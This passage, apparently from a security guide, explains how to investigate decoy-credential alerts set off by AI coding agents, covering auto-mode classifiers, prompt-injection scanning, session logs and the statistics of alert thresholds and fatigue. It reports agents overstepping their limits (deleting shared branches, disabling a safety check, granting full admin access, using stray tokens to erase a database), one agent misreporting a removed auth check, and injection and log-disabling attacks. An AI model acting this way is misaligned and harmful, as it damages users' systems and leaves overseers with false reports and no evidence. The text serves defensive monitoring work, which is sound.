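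Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows file reads and text searches with its built-in tools, as well as edits inside the project folder. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode ignores any that would let arbitrary code run, such as a rule allowing every Python command. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file operations outside the project.

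For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other requests it issued. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages, the descriptions attached to its tool calls, and the tool outputs, such as files and web pages. Claude's messages could otherwise lead the classifier to treat a dangerous step as implicitly approved by the user. Tool outputs could expose both the classifier and the agent to an attacker's instructions.

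If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, a classifier that can't see tool outputs can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic tried including Claude's messages and the tool outputs, but the classifier then did worse on overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

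A separate program scans tool outputs for attempts to hijack the agent. When it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the text before the agent receives it. An analyst who found such a warning just before a decoy alert would have good reason to suspect an injection.

The classifier's instructions tell it to consider what an action would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. It then checks the action against more than twenty rules for blocking and a short list of exceptions, and considers whether the user authorised it. An action isn't authorised just because it relates to the user's goal. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

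Anthropic's incident examples show how strict the classifier is meant to be. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project), prepared to delete branches on the shared server. Another, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. A third failed a safety check during a deployment and tried again with the check turned off. A fourth had to provide read-only access to billing data but tried to grant full administrative control. The classifier is meant to block all four actions, even though each agent was working on what its user wanted.

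It works in two stages. The first produces a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it says no problem exists, the action goes ahead. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same material and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
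| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut mistaken blocks by about 95%, but it also let through some actions that the first stage had caught, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% corresponds to 9 of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

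In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, a user said "Clean up the PR", referring to a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. An analyst can easily make the same mistake with a decoy alert by finding a request that roughly fits and not checking whether it covers what the agent did.

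The same logic applies to credentials. Claude Code may read a file without review, but the default rules block "scanning credential stores for usable tokens", and Anthropic lists the search after the login error as an example of what auto mode should stop. A single read has many innocent explanations, but a search for any key that works suggests that the agent is about to use one nobody gave it. However, Claude Code's built-in text search also skips review, so the classifier probably examines such a search only if the agent runs it through a shell command.

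Anthropic has changed auto mode since March. By November the classifier ran on the newer Sonnet 5 model by default and trusted only the working folder and the code servers configured when the session started. Anthropic has also added rules about where secrets may go, and the classifier now checks whether code is being uploaded to a public destination. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after the AI safety startup Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

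Another test is only weak evidence that the classifier stops prompt injections, because very few succeed even without it. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. When Anthropic's latest models ran without permission checks, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded.

### What carries over to decoy alerts

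Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to decide whether an action may go ahead, and Anthropic didn't build it to judge decoy alerts. The classifier can block a dangerous action without identifying its cause, but an analyst reviewing a decoy alert needs to know the cause to choose a response. If the agent was hijacked, the analyst has to find the source of the instructions and everyone else who may have received them. If the agent was overeager, it mainly needs tighter permissions.

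The classifier's error rates don't carry over either, because they apply to tool calls that mostly have nothing to do with credentials, and a read trigger will often fire on an action the classifier never reviewed. Given the classifier's misses, an "allow" verdict is weak evidence of innocence. A block is also weak evidence of an attack, since Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses auto mode, included at least one block.

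Like the classifier, the analyst can still assess an action's effect separately from the user's consent, and avoid relying on the agent's account. Withholding tool outputs makes less sense after an alert, because a person can read hidden instructions without carrying them out, and in session B the README contained the only direct evidence of an attacker. If the team uses a language model to sort alerts, however, an attacker's text could influence that model too.

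### Reconstructing a session from process logs

Elastic's July 2026 investigation of a developer's Mac shows how much an analyst can learn from process logs. The problem was the same, although no decoys were involved. Elastic noticed the machine both because it had contacted a web domain with a bad reputation and because its behaviour had triggered alerts.

In the analysts' timeline, Elastic's software flagged programs used for private network connections on 20 July. The next day a Python script contacted an analytics server, apparently to retrieve data. On 22 July, AI tools started an unusual number of other programs.

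The most suspicious activity came on 23 July, when commands running under Claude Code repeatedly requested a login page until it loaded, then sent a user name and password and fetched a summary of spending. The page's address came from a free tunnel service, which makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. The session opened another tunnel through Cloudflare and installed LaunchAgents, settings that make macOS start programs automatically, to keep the tunnels running after a restart.

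An intruder setting up remote access might do all of this, but so might an agent working for a developer who wanted to reach a dashboard from elsewhere. Malware often contacts its controller in a loop, and the commands included a status message in Russian. However, the Russian word means "check", and the commands discarded the page's content during login tests, as a script would if it only needed to know whether the page was working.

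Elastic doesn't choose between the two explanations and advises analysts to record both. The dashboard explanation seems somewhat more likely, because the session published a program on the laptop and then tested a public address, and the automatic start-up settings covered the tunnels and a server together. If the login page was on that laptop, the password went back to the developer's own program. But the dashboard was open to the internet, so Elastic is right that nobody should close the alert just because Claude Code was involved.

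One of Elastic's clues is weaker than it looks. Elastic's analysts write that the session needed fewer approvals because someone had started Claude Code with options such as "--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions". According to Anthropic, that option only makes the unrestricted mode available, and the user still has to switch the mode on. The process log records how Claude Code started, but not whether anyone later changed the mode.

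The largest gap in the evidence is what the developer asked Claude to do. Elastic doesn't report asking the developer, though knowing whether they had told Claude to publish a dashboard might have resolved much of the uncertainty. The analysts also had to guess the exact command that opened the Cloudflare tunnel, because it wasn't in their logs.

### What agent session logs add

Claude Code can send its session log to a company's monitoring system. Each user request has an identifier, and every tool call made in response has the same one. In the matched pair, an analyst could start from the search at 14:02 and find the request about the payment test and everything the agent did to fulfil it. The log also records changes of permission mode, which would have helped Elastic.

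For each tool call, the log records whether the decision to allow it came from the user, an automated check the company added, or the configuration. "Configuration" can mean that an administrator allowed the command, the user approved something similar earlier in the session, or Claude Code considers the tool safe, and the entry doesn't show which. Some records are more detailed. For example, Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, can export the classifier's verdict and the category it assigned, so an analyst may be able to see why auto mode blocked something.

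By default, Claude Code's logs leave out the text of requests and the details of tool calls, which are most of what a decoy investigation needs. Unless the company turns them on, the analyst may learn that the agent read a file at 14:02 but not which file, or what the user had asked for. Even with details on, the log shortens any value over 512 characters, which could cut off part of a long piece of encoded data.

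An optional tracing feature can also record the text the agent read, including the hidden instructions in session B. But it would copy real passwords into the monitoring system whenever the agent opened a file containing them, so the team would have to protect that system as carefully as the original files.

Investigators need both session logs and process logs. If malware starts Claude Code, as it did in the s1ngularity attack, the session log may contain a request under the developer's account that the developer never typed. The process log can show that an installation script started the agent. When Claude Code uses its built-in file read, the process log may show only that Claude Code opened the file, but the session log shows the request that prompted the read.

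An attacker may also try to turn off the session log. Anthropic prevents a project's settings file from turning logging on or redirecting it, but the file can turn a log off unless that setting is fixed elsewhere, for example in the central configuration of the company using the agent. Without that protection, a malicious project could disable the log before the agent reads anything, and some of the evidence would never be recorded.

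### How much to trust the agent's explanation

An agent asked why it opened the decoy will usually answer fluently, but it may leave out the part that matters. In session B, the agent could truthfully report that it had searched for the payment setting and fixed the test.

Agents sometimes give wrong explanations for their actions even when no attacker is involved. Qu and colleagues asked Claude Code to make a failing test pass. The test failed because a function meant to check users' permissions rejected everyone. The agent changed the function to let everyone in, then reported that it now ran the program "after the auth check", although the code had only a comment where the check would go. In another run, OpenHands described a folder as temporary leftovers and deleted it, although a file inside was marked "do not delete".

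Qu and colleagues call the first explanation a rationalisation of a strategic choice. The record supports only the conclusion that the agent's description of its work was false. It doesn't show whether the model had represented the change as a breach and then disguised it, or had produced a poor fix and a poor summary. This hardly matters for the analyst, who has the code and can easily check the claim against it.

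An agent's explanation is most useful when it contains claims the analyst can check. If the agent reports that it opened .env.backup because the test mentioned it, the analyst can look at the test. If it reports that the user approved a key, the request should be in the log. An explanation that passes these checks adds little to the evidence that confirmed it, though it may help the analyst find that evidence faster.

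Some models write out their reasoning before they act, so it deserves slightly more attention. Anthropic notes that this reasoning can reveal bad intentions behind actions that look harmless. A plan to hide a key from the user would be a serious warning, but a plan that seems harmless could leave out the real reason for the action. Claude Code's exported response logs also exclude this reasoning, so many analysts won't have it.

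### False alarm or correct alert

Even when the analyst knows exactly what happened, people can disagree about whether an alert was a false alarm. Suppose an agent hits a login error, searches for another key and tries the decoy. By the usual definition this is a false alarm, because nobody attacked the company. But the agent used a credential that nobody had offered it, and one can argue that decoys are meant to catch exactly that.

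The argument for calling the alert correct is that the agent could have done harm with a real key. In the PocketOS incident, an agent found a token unrelated to its task and erased a production database. A decoy in the same place might have revealed that habit before it did harm. If the team calls the alert false, it could be encouraged to move the decoy or silence the agent's alerts, and the next search might find a working key. The search would count against the agent under both Qu and colleagues' definition of an overeager action and Anthropic's default rules.

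Counting alerts set off by harmless agents as successes can make almost any decoy look accurate. A seller could claim that nearly every agent that touched the decoy had exceeded its authority, and report perfect precision, even if the security team had spent hours looking for an intruder who didn't exist. Most teams plant decoys to detect intruders, so they need to know how often an alert leads to one.

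The boundary of authority is also less certain than the presence of an attacker. The two people who checked 50 of Qu and colleagues' runs by hand judged 15 and 19 of them overeager, and they agreed with each other on 88% of the runs. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because both of them judged most runs acceptable. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

p_e = (15/50)(19/50) + (35/50)(31/50) = 0.548

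κ = (0.88 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548) = 0.73

Here p_e is the agreement expected by chance, and κ would be 1 if the reviewers always agreed. A value of 0.73 is respectable, but the reviewers saw the software's verdict before giving their own, which probably increased their agreement. They also judged prepared scenarios with written boundaries. Analysts working from a vague request and an incomplete log would presumably disagree more.

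The better solution is to record hostility and authority separately. Anthropic did something similar when it reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one on how much harm the action could do and, on a second scale, on how explicitly the user had asked for it. For decoy alerts, the record could look like this:

| What the analyst finds | Hostile cause? | Beyond what the user authorised? | Main response |
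|---|---|---|---|
| The agent searched the project for a setting | No | No | Move the decoy or change its trigger |
| The agent looked for another key after a login error | No | Yes | Restrict the agent's access and tell the developer |
| The agent obeyed hidden instructions | Yes | Yes | Stop the session, replace exposed keys and trace the instructions |
| Malware started the agent | Yes | Yes | Isolate the machine and replace exposed keys |

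With these records, the second case counts as a false alarm when the team measures how well its decoys find attackers, and as a breach of scope when the team decides what the agent may do. A decoy that produces many such alerts is a poor intruder alarm in that location, but it may be a useful test of the agent.

If an agent has done damage, the response should be just as urgent when no attacker is behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, with no outside attacker directing them. Responders to such an alert have to stop the agents and contain the damage before deciding how to classify the incident.

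## Setting the alert threshold

An analyst can take half an hour or more to work out what an agent was doing, so a security team can't investigate every decoy alert. The team needs a threshold for how strong the evidence must be before an analyst investigates. The right threshold depends on how rare attacks are, how serious each kind of mistake is and, in practice, how many analysts there are.

### From false alarms to precision

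Suppose a company's agents run N sessions, and a share p of them, the base rate, are hostile. If a decoy fires in a share s of the hostile sessions, they produce Nps alerts. If it also fires in a share f of the honest sessions, they produce N(1 − p)f false alarms. Precision is the number of hostile alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels out:

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' rule, which Axelsson (2000) applied to computer intrusion alarms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by its error rates alone and ignore how rare intrusions are. Axelsson imagines a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. An alarm that catches every intrusion and goes off for only one in 100,000 harmless events has a precision of 66%. If it goes off for one in 1,000 harmless events, there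 are 100 false alarms a day and precision drops to about 2%. The detection rate affects precision much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them reduces precision only from 66% to 58%.

The same calculation works for coding agents. All the numbers in this example are assumed. A company's agents run 20,000 sessions a day on 20 working days a month, and one session a month is hostile, so p is 1 in 400,000. The company has one decoy with a read trigger and another with a use trigger, and each catches 90% of hostile sessions.

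| | Read trigger | Use trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sessions that fire it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| False alarms a day | 200 | 0.2 |
| False alarms a month | 4,000 | 4 |
| Precision | 0.02% | 18% |

An analyst would have to go through about 4,400 read alerts to find one attack, but only five or six use alerts.

The assumed 1% could be far too low for a decoy in a project's own settings file, since Roleke's agents read at least one planted secret every time they set up a project. Assuming the same detection rate for both triggers also overstates how well the use trigger performs, because some thieves never try the key. But if the use trigger caught only half of the hostile sessions, its precision would still be 11%, about 500 times that of the read trigger.

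The base rate is the hardest number to find. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) uses a rate of 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions, from a 1998 test of intrusion alarms sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. That is 26 times the rate assumed here, and it would raise the use trigger's precision to 85%. But the experimenters inserted the attacks themselves on a simulated network, so the rate reflects how they designed the test. A company can count its own confirmed incidents, but it will miss any attack that nobody noticed. For the read trigger, precision is almost exactly proportional to the base rate, so if the assumed rate is ten times too high, the calculated precision will be about ten times too high as well.

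Axelsson also considers what it means when no alarm is raised. In the example, if the read trigger doesn't fire, the chance that a session is hostile falls from 1 in 400,000 to about 1 in 4 million. An operator learns little from this, because the session was almost certainly harmless to begin with.

### When an alert is worth investigating

Low precision doesn't by itself make an alert worthless. Let q be the probability that an alert has a hostile cause. If the analyst has no other evidence, q is simply the decoy's precision. Let Ci be the cost of a needless investigation and Cm the loss from ignoring a hostile session. Investigating wastes (1 − q)Ci on average, while ignoring the alert loses qCm on average. The team should therefore investigate when

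qCm > (1 − q)Ci

which rearranges to

q > Ci / (Ci + Cm)

Ulvila and Gaffney reach an equivalent rule by working backwards through a decision tree. They include in Ci the responder's time and the disruption to users during the investigation. Their Cm covers the damage an intruder does before anyone responds, plus the cost of restoring the system. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general version and points out that it can be rational to act on something that probably isn't true. For example, a bank may refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

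If a needless investigation costs $100 and an ignored attack costs $1 million, alerts are worth investigating when their precision is above about 0.01%. Even the read alerts, at 0.02%, exceed this cut-off. Each month, the company would spend $400,000 on false alarms to prevent an average loss of $900,000.

However, this result depends on the rule's assumption that an investigation prevents the whole loss. In the invented payment session B, the agent posted the keys two minutes after it opened the decoy. If investigations prevented only 40% of the loss on average, they would save $360,000 a month, which is less than they would cost.

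The calculation also treats the read trigger as the company's only alarm. If the use trigger already catches 90% of hostile sessions, the read trigger can add at most the remaining 10%. Even if it caught nine-tenths of those, it would prevent $90,000 of losses a month and require $400,000 of investigations. Its alerts may still arrive earlier, which could matter a lot against an attacker who moves quickly, but the company would have to estimate that benefit separately.

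A setting that raises fewer false alarms can still cost more overall. Ulvila and Gaffney give an example in which missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. At the base rate from the DARPA test, the cheapest setting for one of their detectors catches 72% of intrusions, and by the precision formula, about three-quarters of its alarms are false. A quieter setting catches 60%, and about 34% of its alarms are false. By their cost formula, it costs about 40% more because the extra missed intrusions cost more than the false alarms it avoids.

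If the invented company relied on the read trigger alone, false alarms and missed attacks would together cost it $500,000 a month. The use trigger alone would cost less as long as it caught slightly more than half of the hostile sessions. The share that a real use trigger catches depends on how many thieves try the credentials they steal, which nobody has measured for attacks through coding agents.

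### When there aren't enough analysts

At 30 minutes each, 200 read alerts a day would take 100 analyst-hours, the full working day of more than 12 people. Few companies would hire that many analysts to monitor a decoy key, even if the cost rule justified it. Staffing usually limits the number of alerts a company can investigate well before the cost of an investigation does.

Suppose the team can spare eight hours a day, enough to investigate 16 of the 200 alerts. If it picks them at random, it has an 8% chance of picking the one from the hostile session. Since the decoy fires in only 90% of hostile sessions, the overall chance of catching the attack is about 7%. The use alerts would take the same team about two and a half hours a month.

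A backlog of alerts delays investigations, and an investigation that starts three days late prevents less damage. The team therefore has to decide in advance which alerts to examine first and which to leave alone.

### A small error rate over a long session

The rates in the example are per session, but developers of detection software often publish error rates per action. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless call has a probability a of causing one, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n calls is

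1 − (1 − a)^n

Anthropic's auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls. Over 200 independent harmless calls, the chance of at least one mistaken block is about 55%. An alarm that checked each of 200 calls in a session would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 20 million per call to match the use trigger's assumed rate of 1 in 100,000 sessions.

Real calls aren't independent, though. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, whether mistaken or correct. Independent mistakes at the 0.4% rate would produce that figure if sessions averaged about 26 reviewed calls. So would 200-call sessions if the mistakes came in bursts, say eight in one session out of ten and none in the other nine. Bursts are plausible because an agent that hits an obstacle tends to try something similar. Anthropic doesn't report how long Gusto's sessions are, so we can't tell which explanation is right.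 A team that wants to know its rate per session should count the affected sessions directly.

It should also combine all the alerts from one session into a single case. The invented invoice session produced three alerts, but an analyst needs to investigate it only once. More alerts don't necessarily make a problem clearer. In slides for an engineering conference, Rabenstein (2016) recalls an outage at the music service SoundCloud that triggered a single alert. People complained in the internal review that such a bad outage should have triggered more.

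Auto mode applies this kind of threshold to whole sessions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. The user must step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If mistaken blocks were independent, three in a row would occur in about one 200-call session in 80,000. The true rate is probably much higher because mistaken blocks come in bursts, but waiting for repeated blocks still spares the user many interruptions.

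### Log, queue or page

Engineers who run large websites have a similar problem with fault alerts. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* advises that every page (an alert that interrupts someone immediately) should be urgent and require action, because a person can react with urgency only a few times a day. In Rabenstein's slides, a problem that needs action now goes to the pager, one that can wait becomes a ticket, and information that needs no action goes into a log.

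This advice was meant for outages, which users notice anyway, whereas a theft of keys may go unnoticed if nobody looks for it. The three levels still suit decoys, because reading a decoy is much weaker evidence than using it. The table continues the example, on the assumption that a second sign of trouble accompanies 1% of honest reads and half of hostile ones. Traffic to the company that runs the model doesn't count as sending data out.

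| What happens | Response | False alarms a month | Analyst time on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads a decoy | Log it | About 3,960 | None |
| An agent reads a decoy and there is a second sign | Queue it for the same day | About 40 | 20 hours |
| Someone uses the decoy or sends it out | Page an analyst | 4 or slightly more | 2 hours or slightly more |

Requiring a second sign raises the precision of the queued alerts to about 1.1%, roughly 50 times the precision of alerting on a read alone. A warning from a prompt-injection scanner or an unfamiliar package installed a few minutes earlier would be a good second sign, but a failed login would not.

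Waiting for more evidence gives an intruder more time to act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to responding to every signal, which is expensive, and to ignoring them, which makes the alarm useless. Waiting a few hours may be reasonable when a human intruder explores for days, but in session B the keys would already have been stolen by the time an analyst opened the queue. Paging an analyst when the agent posted the file would also be too late to keep the keys secret, but the company could replace them before the thief had done much with them.

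The logged reads are still useful when a use trigger fires, because the analyst can check which sessions had read the decoy and whether other keys were in the same file.

Google also advises automating any response that doesn't require intelligence. After a use alert, software could pause the agent's session until an analyst has reviewed the alert. At four false alarms a month, this would interrupt four developers a month, while pausing sessions on every read would interrupt 200 developers a day.

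### Calibrating a threshold on harmless sessions

A simple decoy either fires or doesn't, so it has no sensitivity to adjust. But a team that combines several signs into one suspicion score has to choose the score that triggers an alert. *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, by Kargi Chauhan and Pratibha Revankar of the University of California, Santa Cruz, tests split conformal calibration, which sets this threshold using examples known to be harmless.

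The software scores each harmless example for suspicion and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α with n examples, the standard method uses as its threshold the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 examples and an α of 1%, that is the 990th score. A new harmless example then has at most a 1% chance of scoring higher. The guarantee holds only if new examples resemble the old ones closely enough that their order could be shuffled without changing the statistics, a condition called exchangeability.

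Calibration limits f, the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't guarantee a particular precision, which also depends on the base rate. A very low limit requires a lot of data. For an α of 1 in 100,000, the team needs at least 99,999 harmless sessions. The invented company's agents would produce that many in five working days, but the team would have to know that none was hostile. With exactly 99,999 sessions, the threshold is the highest score among them. One unnoticed attack could therefore set the threshold, and later attacks that scored no higher would not trigger an alert.

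Chauhan and Revankar planted decoy credentials in the text that a model could see and scanned its answers for them. In a small set of scenarios, precision and recall (the share of attacks caught) were both 100%, with or without calibration. Calibration raised coverage from 98.4% to 99.8%, above the 99% target, without anyone tuning the threshold by hand. Coverage in this method normally means the share of harmless examples that stay within the threshold. Because precision was perfect either way, the test doesn't show that calibration prevents false alarms. That precision also wouldn't carry over to a company where one session in 400,000 is hostile.

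In a separate test, a detector that looked for decoys in the model's answers had a reported false-alarm rate of 0.00 on 1,000 harmless prompts and caught 30% of the attacks. A simple text search can miss a decoy that the model has encoded, which may partly explain the low detection rate.

Even if 0.00 means no false alarms at all, 1,000 prompts are too few to show that the rate is as low as the example needs. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 1,000 prompts that is 0.3%, which would mean 60 false alarms a day at the invented company if each session were one prompt. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, which would take 15 working days to collect.

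Chauhan and Revankar's full system catches 94% of attacks by also monitoring the model's internal activity and the gradual leakage of secrets over a conversation. Any part of the system can raise an alarm, so the false alarms add up to 1.8% of harmless prompts. That would be 360 a day in the example, more than the read trigger causes. Most companies couldn't run the whole system, because providers of closed models don't give customers access to the models' internal activity.

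For coding agents, the most serious gap is that the prototype doesn't check the values an agent sends to its tools. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot because agents often use credentials in these values rather than in their written answers. Neither detection figure therefore shows how well the system would catch a coding agent that put a stolen key into a command.

### More decoys don't raise precision

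Planting more decoys might look like a cheap improvement, since by the formula from *Caught in the Act(ivation)* it makes a thief who picks one credential at random more likely to set off the alarm. But an honest agent that tries a random key after a login error has the same chance of setting it off. Call this chance d. If an agent tries a random key in a share h of hostile sessions and a share g of honest ones, then s is hd, f is gd, and

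precision = phd / (phd + (1 − p)gd) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)g)

The chance d cancels out, and the number of decoys with it. More decoys catch more thieves, but cause proportionally more false alarms.

Suppose there are four real keys and a detector that never misses. Every month, one thief strikes, and an agent tries one key at random in each of 20 honest sessions.

| | 1 decoy | 16 decoys |
|---|---|---|
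| False alarms a month | 4 | 16 |
| Chance of catching a thief who tries one key | 20% | 80% |
| Precision against that thief | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Chance of catching a thief who tries every key | 100% | 100% |
| Precision against that thief | 20% | 5.9% |

Extra decoys help catch a thief who tries only one key, if the team can handle the false alarms. One decoy is enough to catch malware that tries every key, so the other 15 only reduce precision.

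Decoys catch fewer thieves when thieves can recognise some of them. Using three models of secret-scanning software, Weinberg estimates that scanners would flag 13% of PHANTOM's decoys and 39.1% of those made from generic templates. If a thief discarded every flagged key and an honest agent didn't check, the chance of catching the thief with one decoy would fall from 20% to about 17% with PHANTOM and 12% with templates. The number of false alarms would stay the same, so precision would also fall.

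Decoys worked much better in an experiment with people, where they made up a similar share of the items. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, describes a study by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers approving loans and could earn a larger commission by improperly referring customers to a private lender. When fake requests with tempting commissions made up 20% of the list, they helped the researchers detect all the improper referrals. A banker who makes many such referrals is likely to pick a fake eventually, which may explain much of the difference from the 20% in the table. Honest bankers also had no reason to refer anyone to the private lender, so only dishonest ones would refer a decoy.

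For agents, the team can get closer to this by making honest guessing rarer. Chauhan and Revankar warn that their formula doesn't hold if an attacker has clues about which credential works, but an honest agent should have those clues. If the user names the AWS profile to use, the agent has less reason to try the others, so g falls while a separate thief still has to guess. However, a thief who has hijacked the agent can see the same instruction and may go straight to the real credential.

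### When the agents change

A model update can make an alert threshold wrong even if no one changes the threshold. Suppose the new model is more persistent, and an honest agent now tries the decoy key in 1 session in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The company would have 40 false alarms a month instead of four, and the use trigger's precision would fall from 18% to about 2%. Calibrating on last month's sessions wouldn't prevent this, because they came from a model that tried the key less often.

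Agent products change quickly, which can make test results out of date. The prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs used the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. When Anthropic published the results on 7 August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's automatic reviewer the week before, which could change the results. Google gives a similar warning about monitoring in general, saying that an alert that is very rare now may become frequent as the system changes.

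A tenfold increase in false alarms is easy to notice, but a doubling is much harder to detect. At four false alarms a month, the company should see about one a week, and five or more in a week would happen by chance only about once in five years. The company could therefore flag any week with at least five. After a tenfold increase, nearly every week would meet that threshold, but after a doubling, it would take about 19 weeks on average for one to do so.

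A drop in alerts also needs checking. The new model may be more careful, or it may have learned to recognise the decoys, or somebody may have deleted them. At four false alarms a month, a week without alerts is normal, but a month without any should happen by chance only about once in 55 months. The team can check that the alarm still works by trying the decoy key.

Testing a new model before rollout can reveal only large changes in the false alarm rate. If 300 test sessions cause no false alarms, the team can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but 1% is still a thousand times the rate assumed for the use trigger. The team could instead give the update to a tenth of its developers first. Their 2,000 sessions a day would produce about one false alarm a week at the new rate of 1 in 10,000, compared with one every ten weeks at the old rate.

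The base rate can also change. During a campaign like the s1ngularity attack, there might be ten hostile sessions a month instead of one. Elkan proves a formula for updating a probability when only the base rate has changed, which amounts to multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new base odds to the old. The precision of the use trigger would rise from 18% to about 69%, and that of the read trigger from 0.02% to 0.2%. For a week or two, the team might reasonably queue reads that it normally only logs, starting with machines that had installed an affected package. The formula doesn't help with a new model, because the honest sessions change too. The team then has to measure f again.

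A security team may have to raise the threshold for a while if false alarms increase faster than it can fix their cause. Engineers on Google's Bigtable database once received so many alerts that they turned off the email alerts and temporarily relaxed the performance target that set off the others. This gave them time to fix the underlying problems. In the same way, a security team could move a noisy decoy's alerts from the pager to the queue while it looks for a better place for the decoy, and keep the pager for decoys that harmless agents still don't touch.

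## How repeated false alarms weaken the response

People still have to answer the alerts that pass even a well-chosen threshold. When most of those alerts prove harmless, attention and response decline, which is called alert fatigue. A fatigued team can miss a thief even when the decoy works and the alert arrives.

To stop a thief, the team needs several things to go right in turn:

Pr(stopped) = Pr(alert fires) × Pr(someone opens it) × Pr(they recognise the attack) × Pr(they act in time)

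Suppose a decoy fires in 90% of hostile sessions. An attentive team opens every alert, recognises 90% of the attacks and acts in time on 80% of those, so it stops 65% of all attacks. After months of false alarms, the team opens only half of the alerts, recognises 70% of the attacks among them and acts in time on 60% of those. It now stops 19% of attacks, although the decoy fires just as often. If someone mutes the alert, the team stops none. These numbers are invented, but researchers have studied each of these kinds of decline.

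### Experiments with unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 undergraduates a task that demanded concentration and manual skill. Alarms based on those in civilian aircraft cockpits interrupted the task, and their colours and sounds signalled three levels of urgency. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true.

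About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none of them.

Matching the response rate to an alarm's precision wastes most of the alarm's value. A person who answers a quarter of the alarms, without knowing which are true, misses three-quarters of the true ones. The invented company's use trigger has a precision of 18% and produces about five alerts a month. A team that matched its response rate to this precision would investigate about one of them and miss roughly four attacks in five. At the costs assumed earlier, it should investigate all five.

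Security analysts may do better than the students, since answering alerts is their job and the students had another task to finish. But analysts also have other alerts waiting, and alarms from many decoys that agents touch would be far less reliable than the least reliable alarm in the experiment.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) used a task closer to security work. Its 52 volunteers, many of them computer security students, played junior analysts. Each alarm reported that one user had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. The volunteers had to decide whether to pass the alarm to a senior analyst or dismiss it as harmless, for example because the user had connected through a private network. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, while the other saw 7 true and 43 false.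 Nobody told either group how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

| Result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of true alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Median precision of the alarms passed on | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Average share of correct decisions | 75% | 76% |

The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. This may be because people spend more time verifying a warning when they can't rely on it, an explanation that goes back to *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995).

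Most of the drop in precision comes from the mix of alarms, because the second group had many more harmless ones to misjudge. Its judgement wasn't noticeably worse, since the average scores imply that both groups escalated roughly a quarter of the harmless alarms they saw. If the first group had judged the second group's alarms with the same skill, its precision would have been about 31%.

The experiment also found no significant loss in detection. The second group passed on a lower average share of true alarms, 69% compared with 78%, but each person in that group saw only seven true alarms, so the test could easily have missed a moderate decline. The experiment also lasted under an hour, too short to show the effect of months of harmless alerts. In a phishing study by Sawyer and Hancock, which the same paper summarises, people got worse at spotting malicious emails only when 99% of the emails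 were harmless. A decoy with a read trigger could easily produce a higher share of harmless alerts than that.

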